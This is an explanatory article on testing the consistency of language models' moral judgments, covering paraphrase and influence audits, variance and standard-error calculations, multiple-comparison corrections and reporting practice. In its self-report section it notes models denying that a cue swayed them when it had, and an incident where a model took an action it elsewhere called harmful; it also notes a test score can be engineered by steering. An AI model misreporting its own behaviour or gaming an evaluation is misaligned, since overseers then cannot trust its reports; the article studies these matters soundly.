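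Models that agreed with people about the original scenarios also didn't necessarily change their answers for the same reasons people did. GPT-4o mini matched the majority view, or the lack of one, on 13 of the 20 originals. OpenHermes, a small open model, matched it on only 7, yet its shifts after two of the three kinds of change followed people's more closely than GPT-4o mini's did. But with so few scenarios, any correlation below about 0.45 could easily be due to chance, and most of the published correlations are lower.

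Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they included no morally irrelevant changes, so their study covers only the second half of a paired test, the morally relevant changes. We therefore don't know how far an added sentence about the weather would have shifted the same models' answers. But nearly all the shifts were toward breaking the rule, as the added reasons would suggest, which makes it less likely that the models were reacting to extra text in general.

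It is also debatable whether these changes should have mattered. The researchers kept the consequences of each action the same. Someone who judges acts by their outcomes could say the screams don't matter, and someone who believes in strict impartiality could say the same of family ties. A tester who expects a verdict to change is making a moral claim that they have to defend.

Developers can adjust this sensitivity directly. Sauter and Schirmer recorded a small Llama model's internal activity on each original scenario and its changed version, then averaged the differences. Adding this average difference to the model's activity made its answers shift more, and subtracting it made them shift less. Scores on unrelated tests fell by one to three percentage points. So a developer could engineer a good score on sensitivity alone, just as the DeepMind training produced a good score on reordering.

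### Moral performance and moral competence

A model may pass a paired test because its training data included discussions of similar cases. Haas and colleagues address this problem in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, February 2026). They distinguish moral performance, giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, giving those answers because of the morally relevant considerations. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), they adapted the distinction from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who separated a speaker's knowledge of a language from its use.

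A model can imitate the form of moral reasoning without having any stable commitments. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), Haas and colleagues call this obstacle to testing for competence the facsimile problem. Imitation is hard to detect with standard dilemmas because training data contain both the dilemmas and centuries of argument about them. Haas and colleagues therefore recommend new scenarios unlike anything the models have read.

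Another obstacle is that many considerations bear on a moral question, and others only seem to. Joshua May, a co-author, gave examples in an interview with UAB Reporter (2026), the University of Alabama at Birmingham's news site. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, whereas the day of the week makes no difference. May and his co-authors want testers to substitute a wide range of relevant and irrelevant details into each scenario.

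Someone who only wants good advice might still have reason to care whether a model is competent, because competence is probably the best evidence that good performance will continue at scale. For instance, if a hospital wanted a model's help in deciding who receives an organ, no test could cover every case that would come up. But competence can't be observed directly. Even a well-designed set of paired changes measures only performance, and the tester has to infer competence from the results.

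*Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, reviews 69 papers that tested the ethical abilities of language models between 2020 and 2025. All but one asked for verdicts, and 52 compared them with a reference answer, such as a survey of crowd-workers. Only 28 measured consistency. Thirty-three included reasons in the test, but no paper checked whether the reasons a model gave had produced its verdict.

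Snoswell and colleagues object to answer keys because reasonable people disagree about most complex moral questions. They propose judging models as people judge one another. In their account, a reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, supports them with adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike and makes only understandable mistakes. Consistency is only one of these requirements, so the model that always follows a rule could meet it and still fail the others.

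They also think that the usual scenarios do "99% of the work" for the model by presenting only the facts that matter. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues tested this concern in *Discerning What Matters*. On standard short scenarios, the models generally did better than people without training in ethics. But when the researchers hid the morally relevant facts among irrelevant ones, several models did worse than people.

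Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* says that current systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human, and invites doubters to put any moral problem to one of the best models with reasoning switched on. This is a fair test of how well a model can argue, but one impressive answer doesn't show whether the model would give the same verdict if the problem were paraphrased, or a different one if the facts changed.

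Testing a model's reasons is also difficult. When the DeepMind researchers rewarded arguments instead of verdicts, the model became more decisive but no better at judging. Snoswell and colleagues recommend a stricter method, which divides a moral argument into steps and compares each step with the work of human experts. The DeepMind experiment used self-judged arguments, which are a poor substitute for that comparison, so it doesn't refute their method.

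### Pushing a model in both directions

Neutral answers can hide a bias that appears only when someone tries to influence the model. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) looked for such bias in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* by asking each question with no cue, with a cue favouring option A, and with the same cue favouring option B. A cue could be as short as "I personally would prefer to save" followed by the name of a group.

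In the main task, five models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, chose which of two groups to save from death. The groups differed in age, gender, wealth, nationality or handedness, and each had one to ten members. The researchers balanced the group sizes and the order of the options, and asked each question eight times.

They measured the effect of a cue in odds, the chance of choosing a group divided by the chance of not choosing it:

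s(A) = ln(odds of choosing A with a cue for A) − ln(odds of choosing A with no cue)

The same calculation gives s(B), and the asymmetry is s(B) − s(A). Suppose a model saves the old and the young equally often. With a cue for the old (A), it saves the old 55 percent of the time, and with a cue for the young (B), it saves the young 80 percent of the time. Then s(A) is 0.20, s(B) is 1.39 and the asymmetry is 1.19. The model is much easier to push toward the young than toward the old, although it favoured neither group in its original answers.

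Such asymmetries were common. Each combination of a model, a pair of groups and a type of cue counted as one condition. Among the conditions in which the model showed no detectable preference without a cue, 44.4 percent had a statistically significant asymmetry, or 43.0 percent after a correction for the large number of comparisons. On questions from BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, the figure was 39.3 percent before the correction and 28.6 percent after it.

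In DailyDilemmas, a set of everyday conflicts, the cues promoted values instead of groups, and the corrected figure was only 3.4 percent. So the finding may apply mainly to choices between groups of people.

Chance can't explain effects of this size. In the main task, a cue changed the share of choices by 15.0 percentage points on average, while repeating the questions without a cue changed it by 1.1.

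A model can also look neutral while following a firm principle. Because the researchers balanced the group sizes, a model that always saved the larger group would save each kind of person about half the time, and so would look neutral between young and old. A cue might then draw it away from that principle more easily in one direction than in the other.

Some cues had the opposite of their intended effect. For example, DeepSeek chose to save six old people over five young people when given no cue, but a cue in favour of the old led it to save the young in six of eight attempts. Such reversals made up 17.7 percent of the significant effects in the main task. The models often mentioned fairness or discrimination in their written reasoning, so they may have been overcorrecting for what looked like a biased request.

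Resistance to one kind of pressure did not reliably predict resistance to another. In the main task, switching reasoning on reduced the effect of emotional appeals, stated preferences and role-play by 65 percent on average, but more than tripled the effect of three worked examples that favoured one group, apparently because the models treated the examples as clues to what the task required.

An asymmetry isn't necessarily a fault. On the BBQ questions about wealth, the models linked bad traits to poor people 68 percent of the time, but cues moved them away from this stereotype more easily than toward it, which may be desirable. The researchers had removed BBQ's "unknown" option, so the models had to link the trait to one group or the other.

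### Inconsistency and pluralism

Some researchers doubt that perfect consistency is desirable. Stanford HAI's *Can AI Hold Consistent Values?* (2024) reports that Jared Moore and colleagues at Stanford asked several leading models 8,000 questions on 300 topics, with paraphrases and translations into Chinese, German and Japanese. The large models of the time were fairly consistent, sometimes more consistent than people, but they were less consistent on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving.

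"Often, we don't want perfect consistency," Moore told Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. He would rather have models represent a range of ideas on contested questions than always take the same position. A chatbot that gives millions of people the same verdict on euthanasia could narrow a debate in which reasonable people disagree.

But answers that change with the wording don't provide that range. On MoralChoice's question-form consistency measure, a model that splits 60 to 40 on euthanasia in every phrasing gets full marks. A model that always says yes to three phrasings and no to two others scores lower, because the wording then decides which answer each person gets.

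Someone who asks either model once still gets a single verdict and may never learn that another was possible. A pluralist chatbot could instead explain the main positions in one answer, or reason within a moral outlook that the user has described. Both approaches would stay consistent under paraphrasing, since rewording the question would change neither the range of views nor the user's outlook. Snoswell and colleagues likewise want models that treat similar cases alike and that users and communities can steer toward different moral frameworks, within reasonable limits.

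Moore also suggests that a wider range of answers supports the idea that a model is unbiased. He has a stronger case when he says that nobody can attribute a bias to a model whose answers change with each rephrasing, but failing to find one overall bias does not show that the model is balanced. A model that always says yes to some phrasings and no to others is completely one-sided on each of them, and the audit by Blandfort and colleagues found hidden asymmetries even in models whose average answers were neutral.

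### What models say and what they do

Asking models about their own behaviour isn't conclusive either. After some of the choices in their audit, Blandfort and colleagues asked the model whether the prompt contained anything meant to influence it, and whether that influence had worked. In 78 percent of cases where a cue had significantly backfired, the models identified the cue but denied that it had affected their choice.

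Some of those denials could be true. If a cue lowers a choice's share of answers from 50 to 30 percent, four out of five answers may still be the same as they would have been without it. But a denial in one conversation can't rule out an effect that appears across many conversations.

General statements of principle have also been poor predictors of what models judge or do. In tests described in MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, both long out of date, answered consistently within each moral questionnaire, but the values they professed barely predicted their judgments of concrete cases. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that a model often called an action harmful when asked about it separately, even though it had taken that kind of action itself.

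## How many scenarios, phrasings and repeats a claim needs

In studies of moral judgment, researchers often rephrase some of the prompts to see whether the results hold. These robustness checks usually cover far less than the full study, so they may not support its broader claims.

### What two robustness checks support

*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) put Moral Machine dilemmas to 19 models in 107 languages. To limit the cost, it tested paraphrases on only 28 of the 2,033 combinations of model and language (Llama 3 8B and 70B, each in 14 languages). In 75.9 percent of the samples, at least four of the five paraphrases got the same answer.

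Coin tosses would give at least four matching answers out of five only 37.5 percent of the time, less often than the models did, so the models' answers weren't random. With two possible answers and no refusals, at least three of five always match, so the higher agreement the paper reports at that threshold isn't evidence of consistency. Answers to any two paraphrases agreed 81 percent of the time, so a new wording changed about one answer in five. The models ran at temperature zero, so chance probably explains few of those changes.

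The two models checked were among the four whose results varied least between languages, so the other 17 may be less consistent. The study's conclusions also concern averages, such as how often a model spares the young, and flips in opposite directions would cancel out. Recalculating those averages for each paraphrase would have tested the conclusions more directly.

In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) had nine models play repeated games in which acting morally costs money. In one, a company can win customers by violating their privacy. The games came in 32 configurations, and the models' average share of moral actions ranged from 7.9 to 76.3 percent. The researchers also tested three paraphrases of two configurations on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, with five runs of each. The morality score shifted by an average of 1.8 percentage points, with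 a standard deviation of 2.4, and the researchers call the behaviour "highly consistent".

A shift of that size is too small to close the 53-point gap between GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. But Llama 3.3 70B and o3-mini were only 1.8 points apart, and neither was in the check. Two configurations are also too few to represent all 32. If half of the 32 were sensitive to wording, two chosen at random would both be insensitive to it about a quarter of the time.

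### Four sources of error

Suppose a tester puts S scenarios to a model, words each one in the same P ways, and sends every version R times. An answer counts as 1 if it favours a certain kind of action, such as following a moral rule, and 0 if it doesn't. Each answer then equals the model's overall rate plus four departures from it: one for the scenario, one for the phrasing, one for that combination of scenario and phrasing, and one for chance. If the departures are independent, their variances (squared standard deviations) add up. Averaging divides each variance by the number of separate draws behind it:

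Var(average) = V_s / S + V_p / P + V_sp / (S × P) + V_r / (S × P × R)

The square root of the total is the *standard error*, the typical distance between the measured average and the true one. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives a longer version with terms for temperature and for AI judges that score the answers. The four terms here are:

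- *Scenario variance* (V_s). A model may follow the rule about theft and break the one about mercy killing. This is no fault in the model, but another set of scenarios would give another average. Only more scenarios reduce this error.
- *Phrasing variance* (V_p). Some wordings raise or lower the rate across all scenarios. Only more phrasings reduce this error.
- *Interaction variance* (V_sp). A wording may change the answer about the injured deer but not the one about the dying mother. More scenarios and more phrasings both help.
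- *Sampling variance* (V_r). Identical prompts get different answers by chance. Every additional call helps, whatever it asks.

The table uses invented variances of 0.09, 0.0025, 0.02 and 0.12, in the order of the list. Every design costs 10,000 calls.

| Scenarios | Phrasings | Repeats | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.097 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.060 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 0.051 |
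| 100 | 10 | 10 | 0.034 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 0.019 |

With only one phrasing, going from 100 scenarios to 1,000 barely reduces the error, because the phrasing alone contributes an error of 0.05.

This applies when scenarios share templates, as in MoralChoice. If the tester writes separate paraphrases for every scenario, as Bonagiri and colleagues did, the phrasing effects differ between scenarios and mostly average out, so V_p is also divided by S × P. The effect of anything the paraphrases share, such as ending in "yes or no", does not average out.

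### A thousand calls about one scenario

If the claim concerns a single scenario, the scenario term disappears and the two phrasing terms merge into one:

Var(average) = V_p / P + V_r / (P × R)

Suppose the rates for different phrasings have a standard deviation of 0.15 (so V_p is 0.0225) and the sampling variance is 0.20. These figures would fit a model that favours the action about a third of the time on average.

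| Phrasings | Repeats of each | Total calls | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.151 |
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 0.069 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 0.036 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.021 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 0.105 |

Asking one phrasing 1,000 times gives a standard error of about 0.15, or √(0.0225 + 0.0002), where the first term comes from the wording and accounts for almost all of the error. Asking twenty phrasings 50 times each reduces the standard error to about 0.04. Even asking twenty phrasings once each gives a smaller standard error than asking one phrasing 1,000 times.

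A tester who uses only one phrasing can't see the problem, because the standard error calculated from the repeats alone is √(0.20/1,000), or 0.014, less than a tenth of the true figure. A standard deviation of 0.15 across phrasings is not extreme. It was about 0.49 for GPT-4o across Himmelreich's four main phrasings of the trolley problem, whose original prompt Pfeffer and colleagues had sent 1,000 times.

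To estimate the phrasing variance, the tester calculates the variance of the rates across phrasings and subtracts the part due to chance. If the rates have a variance of 0.0265 and each comes from 50 repeats, chance accounts for 0.20/50, or 0.004, and the remaining 0.0225 comes from the wording. This is one reason to repeat each phrasing at least a few times.

### How many phrasings

Under the formula, a tester should use as many phrasings as possible, but each one has to keep the meaning of the question. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, found that rephrasing an instruction could change a model's score and its ranking against other models. They also had people check paraphrases that a language model had written for two collections of tasks, and about 90 percent were correct for one collection and 84 percent for the other. At the lower rate, a tester who needs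 twenty phrasings should draft about 24, and probably more for moral questions, where replacing "may" with "should" changes the meaning.

The calculation behind the formula comes from generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues presented in 1972 as a way to study how far a test score would carry over to other raters, tasks and occasions. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) demonstrates it with simulated scores for 120 short texts by learners of English. Repeated scores from one prompt and one model agreed at about 0.93, where 1 is perfect, but the reliability of a single score was 0.74 once the calculation allowed for other suitable prompts and models. Five repeats raised it to 0.78, while one call with each of four prompts raised it to 0.84. Because the data are simulated, they illustrate the arithmetic but don't show how large these effects are in real models.

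Kishore recommends six to ten checked paraphrases. Fewer give a very poor estimate of the phrasing variance. With the four prompts in the simulation, the 95 percent interval for that variance ran from 0.016 to 0.996. Using nearly identical paraphrases to reach the recommended number makes the variance look smaller than it is.

The gap between the highest and lowest result is a poor substitute for the standard deviation, because it grows as the tester adds phrasings. In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024), the gap for Llama 2 70B averaged 24 points with three paraphrases and 45 points with eleven. The same model can therefore look steadier when tested on three phrasings than on eleven.

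Wording doesn't always matter this much. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Messing found that accuracy ranged only from 83.9 to 85.3 percent across four prompts, and prompt effects made up 2.7 percent of the variance of the average. Messing excluded a fifth prompt because it changed the answer format. It left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many answers were cut off before the model had made its choice. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts to 70 percent. Messing recommends running a small pilot study to find the largest source of error before paying for a large study.

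### How many scenarios and repeats

Miller (2024) works out in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* when repeats stop being worthwhile. In his example, a model's rates on different questions are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. The variance between questions is then 1/12, and the variance between repeated answers to the same question averages 1/6. Asking each question twice instead of once cuts the variance of the overall average by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. Even unlimited repeats can't cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

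Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove chance variation, even though it seems to take less computation. At temperature zero, a rate of 60 percent becomes 100 percent and a rate of 40 percent becomes 0. This triples the variance between questions in the same example, from 1/12 to 1/4. In a moral test, it also makes slight leanings look like firm judgments.

The number of scenarios matters most when the claim goes beyond the ones tested. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on all similar questions. The distinction also applies to moral dilemmas, even though they have no answer key. A claim such as "the model tends to follow rules" has to account for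 variation between scenarios, which is unnecessary for "the model followed the rule in 14 of these 20 dilemmas". According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the guidance, two models may differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider population of questions.

The guidance demonstrates generalized linear mixed models, which can estimate several sources of variance at once and keep predicted rates between 0 and 100 percent. In NIST's example, models averaged about 83 percent on each of two reasoning tasks, one about tables of data and one about logical fallacies. Their results on the tables task were more consistent when a question was repeated but varied more between questions, and the fallacies task showed the opposite pattern. Adding questions would therefore improve the precision of the estimate more for the tables task, while adding repeats would improve it more for the fallacies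 task.

Comparing two models takes many scenarios. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of δ at the usual 5 percent significance level, Miller's formula requires

n = 7.85 × (ω² + σ²_A / K_A + σ²_B / K_B) / δ²

Here ω² is the variance, across scenarios, of the difference between the two models' true rates. The sampling variances of models A and B are σ²_A and σ²_B, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of repeats. If ω² is 1/9 and there are enough repeats to make the sampling variance negligible, detecting a difference of 3 points takes 969 scenarios. Under the same assumptions, a test with 20 scenarios can reliably detect only differences of about 21 points or more. The formula doesn't include phrasing effects.

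### Why a thousand calls are not a thousand observations

Suppose a tester sends 50 calls about each of 20 scenarios, and the model always answers yes to ten of the scenarios and no to the other ten. After the first answer about a scenario, the other 49 add no information, so the tester has only 20 independent observations. The standard error of the share of yes answers for scenarios of this kind is therefore √(0.25/20), or 0.112. Treating all 1,000 answers as independent would wrongly give √(0.25/1,000), or 0.016.

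*Clustered standard errors* correct for this. The calculation adds up the departures from the overall average within each scenario before squaring them:

SE = (1/n) × √[ Σ_c ( Σ_i (y_ci − ȳ) )² ]

where y_ci is answer i about scenario c, ȳ is the average and n is the number of answers. If the answers about a scenario all lean the same way, their departures add up and the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, most of the departures cancel. In the example, the formula gives 0.112.

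In real results from three tests, Miller found that the clustered errors were 1.1, 1.9 and 3.05 times as large as the ordinary ones. The 1.9 comes from a mathematics test that asks each question in several languages, which is much like asking it in several phrasings. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, does this kind of analysis for model evaluations.

Resampling by scenario, a form of *bootstrap*, does the same job without a formula:

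1. Draw as many scenarios as the study has, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the answers to each scenario together, and calculate the average.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the averages.

Huang uses this method to calculate the intervals in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, so their width depends on at most 18 dilemmas even though the study made 1.35 million calls.

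Resampling scenarios doesn't account for error from a phrasing they all share, because every new sample contains that phrasing. Messing shows that leaving out a shared source of error can make an interval too narrow. In a simulation using AI judges' scores for pairs of chatbot answers, the true value was the average over three judges and five prompts. With 2,000 comparisons, 95 percent intervals from one judge and one prompt contained that value only 78 percent of the time, because the large sample narrowed them around a slightly wrong value. A tester whose scenarios share templates therefore needs to resample the phrasings too, or fit a model with a separate phrasing term.

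Himmelreich notes that repeated calls to one model violate the independence that standard statistical tests assume. This matters little for a claim about how often one model answers yes to one prompt on one day, because separate conversations are close to independent draws. But those conversations are not independent evidence about other phrasings, scenarios or dates.

### Why "no significant difference" does not show consistency

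Suppose a model answers yes to one phrasing 50 times out of 100 and to another 58 times out of 100. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from −6 to +22 points. It includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant, but the true shift could still be 20 points. Researchers will get non-significant results more often when they make fewer calls, so treating such a result as proof of consistency makes models look more consistent in small studies.

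An *equivalence test* requires researchers to show that any shift is small. They first choose the largest shift they consider unimportant, say 5 points. They then test separately whether the data rule out an upward shift of 5 points or more and a downward shift of 5 points or more. If both tests succeed at the 5 percent level, which happens when the 90 percent interval lies entirely between −5 and +5, they can call the phrasings equivalent within that margin.

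This takes far more data. If a model's true rate of saying yes is 50 percent for both phrasings, researchers need about 1,700 calls per phrasing for an 80 percent chance of passing the test. If the true rate is 95 percent for both, about 325 are enough. When the claim covers many scenarios, researchers should calculate the shift between phrasings for each scenario and treat those shifts as the observations.

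The margin depends on the purpose. Backmann and colleagues could allow a shift of 20 points and still be sure that GPT-4o acted more morally than DeepSeek-R1 in their games. To rank the two models that were 1.8 points apart, they would need a margin well below 1.8 points.

A small average shift can also hide many individual flips in opposite directions. To claim that individual verdicts are stable, researchers also need to estimate an upper limit on the flip rate and compare it with the noise floor. Madur's ten paraphrase pairs are far too few to do this.

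### Correcting for many comparisons

A significance test at the 5 percent level produces a false alarm in one of every 20 cases where no real difference exists. Jin and colleagues measured six preferences in 19 models, for a total of 114 measurements. If someone tested each one against the human results, about six would appear to differ even if none did.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests. Holm's method is less strict but gives the same protection against even one false alarm. It uses each test's p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there is no real difference. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, where m is the number of tests, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead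 limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest one that is no greater than 0.05 × its rank/m, and accepts that finding and all those with smaller p-values.

With five invented p-values, the methods give different answers:

| p-value | No correction | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
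| 0.001 | Significant | Significant | Significant | Significant |
| 0.011 | Significant | No | Significant | Significant |
| 0.020 | Significant | No | No | Significant |
| 0.030 | Significant | No | No | Significant |
| 0.200 | No | No | No | No |

Holm's method suits a study where any single finding could become the headline, such as "this model values men's lives less". Benjamini–Hochberg suits a search through hundreds of combinations of model and question for effects worth testing again.

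These methods work only if researchers count every comparison, including the phrasings they tried and dropped. Messing gives a formula for how far picking the best of several results inflates a score. If the standard deviation between phrasings is 15 percentage points, then of twenty phrasings, the one that draws the most utilitarian answers would score about 28 points above the average, even before counting chance variation in the answers. Himmelreich recommends registering the method in advance, which would commit researchers to their phrasings before they see the answers.

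Correcting for multiple comparisons can also make a model look more consistent than it is. A strict correction requires stronger evidence for each difference, so a study that compares many phrasings will find fewer significant shifts. Equivalence tests avoid this problem. A claim that every phrasing falls within the margin requires every comparison to pass, so each added phrasing makes the claim harder to establish and no correction is needed.

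## What to report before publishing a claim about a model's morals

Readers can't judge a test of a model's morals unless they know which model answered, what the testers asked and how the testers interpreted each answer. In 2025 and 2026, government bodies and academics published a good deal of advice on reporting AI tests. Nearly all of it is voluntary, and none of the main documents deals specifically with moral claims.

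### What the standards cover

On January 30, 2026, the US standards agency NIST released NIST AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for automated benchmarks, in which software puts a fixed set of questions to a model and scores the answers. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing a benchmark that fits the purpose, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. Keller and colleagues' statistical guidance for NIST is also voluntary. They demonstrate their methods on 22 models and three benchmarks that all have answer keys.

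ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes another NIST draft, from August, as a four-stage method for organisations that want to build their own tests. The method might suit moral questions better than a fixed benchmark, because each organisation chooses which concepts to measure.

In July, government evaluators from nine countries and the European Union published a guide, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026). It tells evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start, explain why their questions measure it, check automated scoring against human judgments, and record every change they make to the prompts. These steps would all improve a moral test. But the guide excludes "propensity evaluations", which measure how likely a model is to respond in a certain way and include moral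 consistency tests. It also excludes the interpretation of results, which is the hardest part of a moral consistency test.

The guide also cites the nearest thing to a binding rule, the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The code requires developers to show that a test supports its conclusion (internal validity), that the conclusion holds outside the test (external validity) and that someone else could get the same result (reproducibility). Signing the code is voluntary, but developers who sign can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is law. These requirements concern developers' own tests of their most powerful models for severe risks, so they don't apply to an outsider's study of how a chatbot answers the trolley problem.

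Two academic papers from 2025 address validity more directly, although their recommendations are not binding. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean and colleagues review 445 benchmarks and recommend that designers define what they want to measure and justify their choice of tasks. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach and colleagues argue that evaluators should distinguish between a broad concept, the precise definition they adopt, and the test they build. Someone who wants to call a model "utilitarian" would first have to say what the word means. It could mean a willingness to sacrifice one person for five, or as much concern for strangers as for friends, and a model could have either without the other.

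### A reporting list

A moral consistency study should report the following:

| What to report | Why |
| --- | --- |
| Exact model version, with the first and last dates of testing | GPT-4o's yes answers to one trolley prompt fell from 30 to 14 percent in nine days |
| App, client or programming interface, with the system prompt and settings | Some clients add far more text to a prompt than the researcher wrote |
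| Reasoning requested and reasoning used | At low effort, Claude Sonnet 5 did no reasoning in 99 percent of its answers |
| Every prompt, word for word | Changing "Should I" to "Should you" raised GPT-4o's yes answers from 14 to 38 in 100 |
| Who wrote the phrasings, how they checked the meaning and which phrasings they dropped | Replacing "may" with "should" changes the question |
| Repeats of each phrasing, and whether each had a new conversation | A model can copy its earlier answer if it is still in the chat |
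| Coding rules, and how often coders agreed | Two people who sorted free-form verdicts on Reddit posts agreed on only about two-thirds |
| Refusals, hedges and unusable answers | Refusals hid o3-mini's willingness to push the man off the footbridge |
| The noise floor | Without it, chance variation can pass for sensitivity to wording |
| The result for each phrasing as well as the average | An average of 50 percent can come from an undecided model or from one that reverses itself |
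| Intervals that allow for the number of scenarios and phrasings | A million calls about 18 dilemmas still cover only 18 dilemmas |
| People's answers to the same questions | People also change their verdicts when someone asks again |
| Raw transcripts | Other researchers can find replies that the original coding misread |
| Which analyses the researchers fixed in advance | The most extreme of twenty phrasings can be far from the average |

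Even careful researchers can easily get some of these items wrong. The best evidence is Huang's supplement to *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, which records several problems in Huang's own data.

### The same name on a different day

Anthropic's documentation says that the company doesn't update the weights or configuration of a model once it has a name. The company may still change the software around the model, such as its safety filters or the program that routes requests, and the documentation says that this can produce "minor differences". Huang compared answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June and August 2026, using matched prompts and the same client:

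| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | June | August |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers with any reasoning, at low effort | 59% | 0% |
| Order effect, reasoning off | −0.176 | −0.091 |
| Yes-no bias, reasoning off | −0.273 | −0.273 |
| Two dilemmas about a vet | Answered | Refused |

The order effect roughly halved, but a tester who tracked only the yes-no bias would have concluded that nothing had changed. The estimate is imprecise because it comes from only 11 matched groups of prompts, though two larger comparisons found falls of 41 to 48 percent. Huang found no announcement of a change and couldn't tell which part of Anthropic's system was responsible.

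Raising the effort setting to its maximum brought the reasoning back but didn't reproduce the June model's behavior. The August model then reasoned before every answer, compared with 59 percent of answers for the June model, but wrote about 80 percent as much reasoning in total. Comparing the two sets of answers would therefore mean comparing two different ways of using the model.

The change also affects one of Huang's findings. Sonnet 4.6's tendency to pick the last answer almost disappeared at maximum reasoning, but Huang collected those answers about two weeks after the others, and the model's behaviour changed in between. Reasoning may therefore explain only part of the drop. Huang acknowledges that both the reasoning setting and the date differed in this comparison.

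Other models were steadier. Huang sent thousands of identical prompts a second time to three models, and the answers matched:

- 97.5 percent of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, after four weeks
- 98.8 percent of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5, after two weeks
- 85.6 percent of the time for GPT-5.6-Luna, after 3 to 14 days

The last figure probably reflects chance rather than drift. Luna's answers matched 85.7 percent of the time after about 14 days and 82.5 percent after about three, so a longer wait didn't make them less alike, though the three-day figure covers only 126 answers. Luna's average stance also hardly changed and seems to stay stable for at least a couple of weeks, even though its single answers are unreliable on any day.

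Huang recommends resending some of the same prompts before combining answers from different dates, and publishing any difference between the old and new answers. Testers should also mix their question forms throughout the collection period. Huang instead tested one form after another, and 13 of the 23 configurations took a week or more, so a change in the model during that time could look like an effect of the question form.

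### What the client adds

A researcher who types a dilemma into a program may not know what the model receives. Huang intercepted the requests that developers' command-line clients send. By default, Anthropic's client sent a 1,295-character prompt along with a 17,766-character system prompt about software engineering, descriptions of 30 tools and roughly 5,500 characters about the computing environment. OpenAI's Codex client added more than 28,000 characters of instructions and eight tools. Both clients still added some text when everything optional was switched off.

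How much this matters depends on the model. Huang compared answers that an earlier project had collected through such clients with answers collected directly through the programming interface. The share of usable answers differed by 41 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning and by 0.2 points for GPT-5.5. The two sets also came from different dates, so the client may not explain the whole difference. Huang could partly separate the effects of client and date in only one case, the order effect in Sonnet 4.6, and there the date accounted for most of the apparent client effect.

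Huang's advice on accessing a model is the closest thing here to a checklist for behavioural research on chatbots. Huang prefers sending requests directly to the programming interface and recording every setting. If researchers have to use a client, they should remove what it adds and save a copy of what it sends. If they can't, they should at least switch off as much as possible and check the rest regularly. Huang rules out using a coding client with its default settings.

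A direct connection doesn't reveal everything either. When Huang gave Claude models a fixed reasoning budget, Anthropic counted exactly 29 more tokens for identical prompts, so something on its side had added text. The setting also affected whether Sonnet 4.6 answered. With reasoning off or at low effort, it refused at least 471 of 480 requests to rate the two dilemmas about a vet. With the fixed budget it refused none, although the median answer used only seven tokens of reasoning. A paper that said only "Claude Sonnet 4.6 refuses these dilemmas" would be wrong about the model with a fixed budget.

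Researchers who want to know what advice the public gets have a good reason to test the public app, including its system prompt. They should then state that their findings apply to the app.

### Lost answers and sealed predictions

Coding rules can fail even when the answer is a single character. In one of Huang's tests, Haiku 4.5 had to reply with a plus or minus sign. The original rule parsed only 12 percent of the replies because the model had put formatting marks around the signs. A rule that ignored the marks parsed 97.5 percent.

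Rejecting answers for their formatting can distort the results as well as shrink the sample. Sonnet 4.6 at maximum effort often put its answer in bold with a full stop, which the strict rule rejected. The rule rejected more answers on dilemmas where the model had a weak preference, which are also the dilemmas where wording has the most influence. Huang publishes the results under both rules. Anyone who drops unusable answers should at least check whether the dropped answers cluster in certain scenarios or phrasings.

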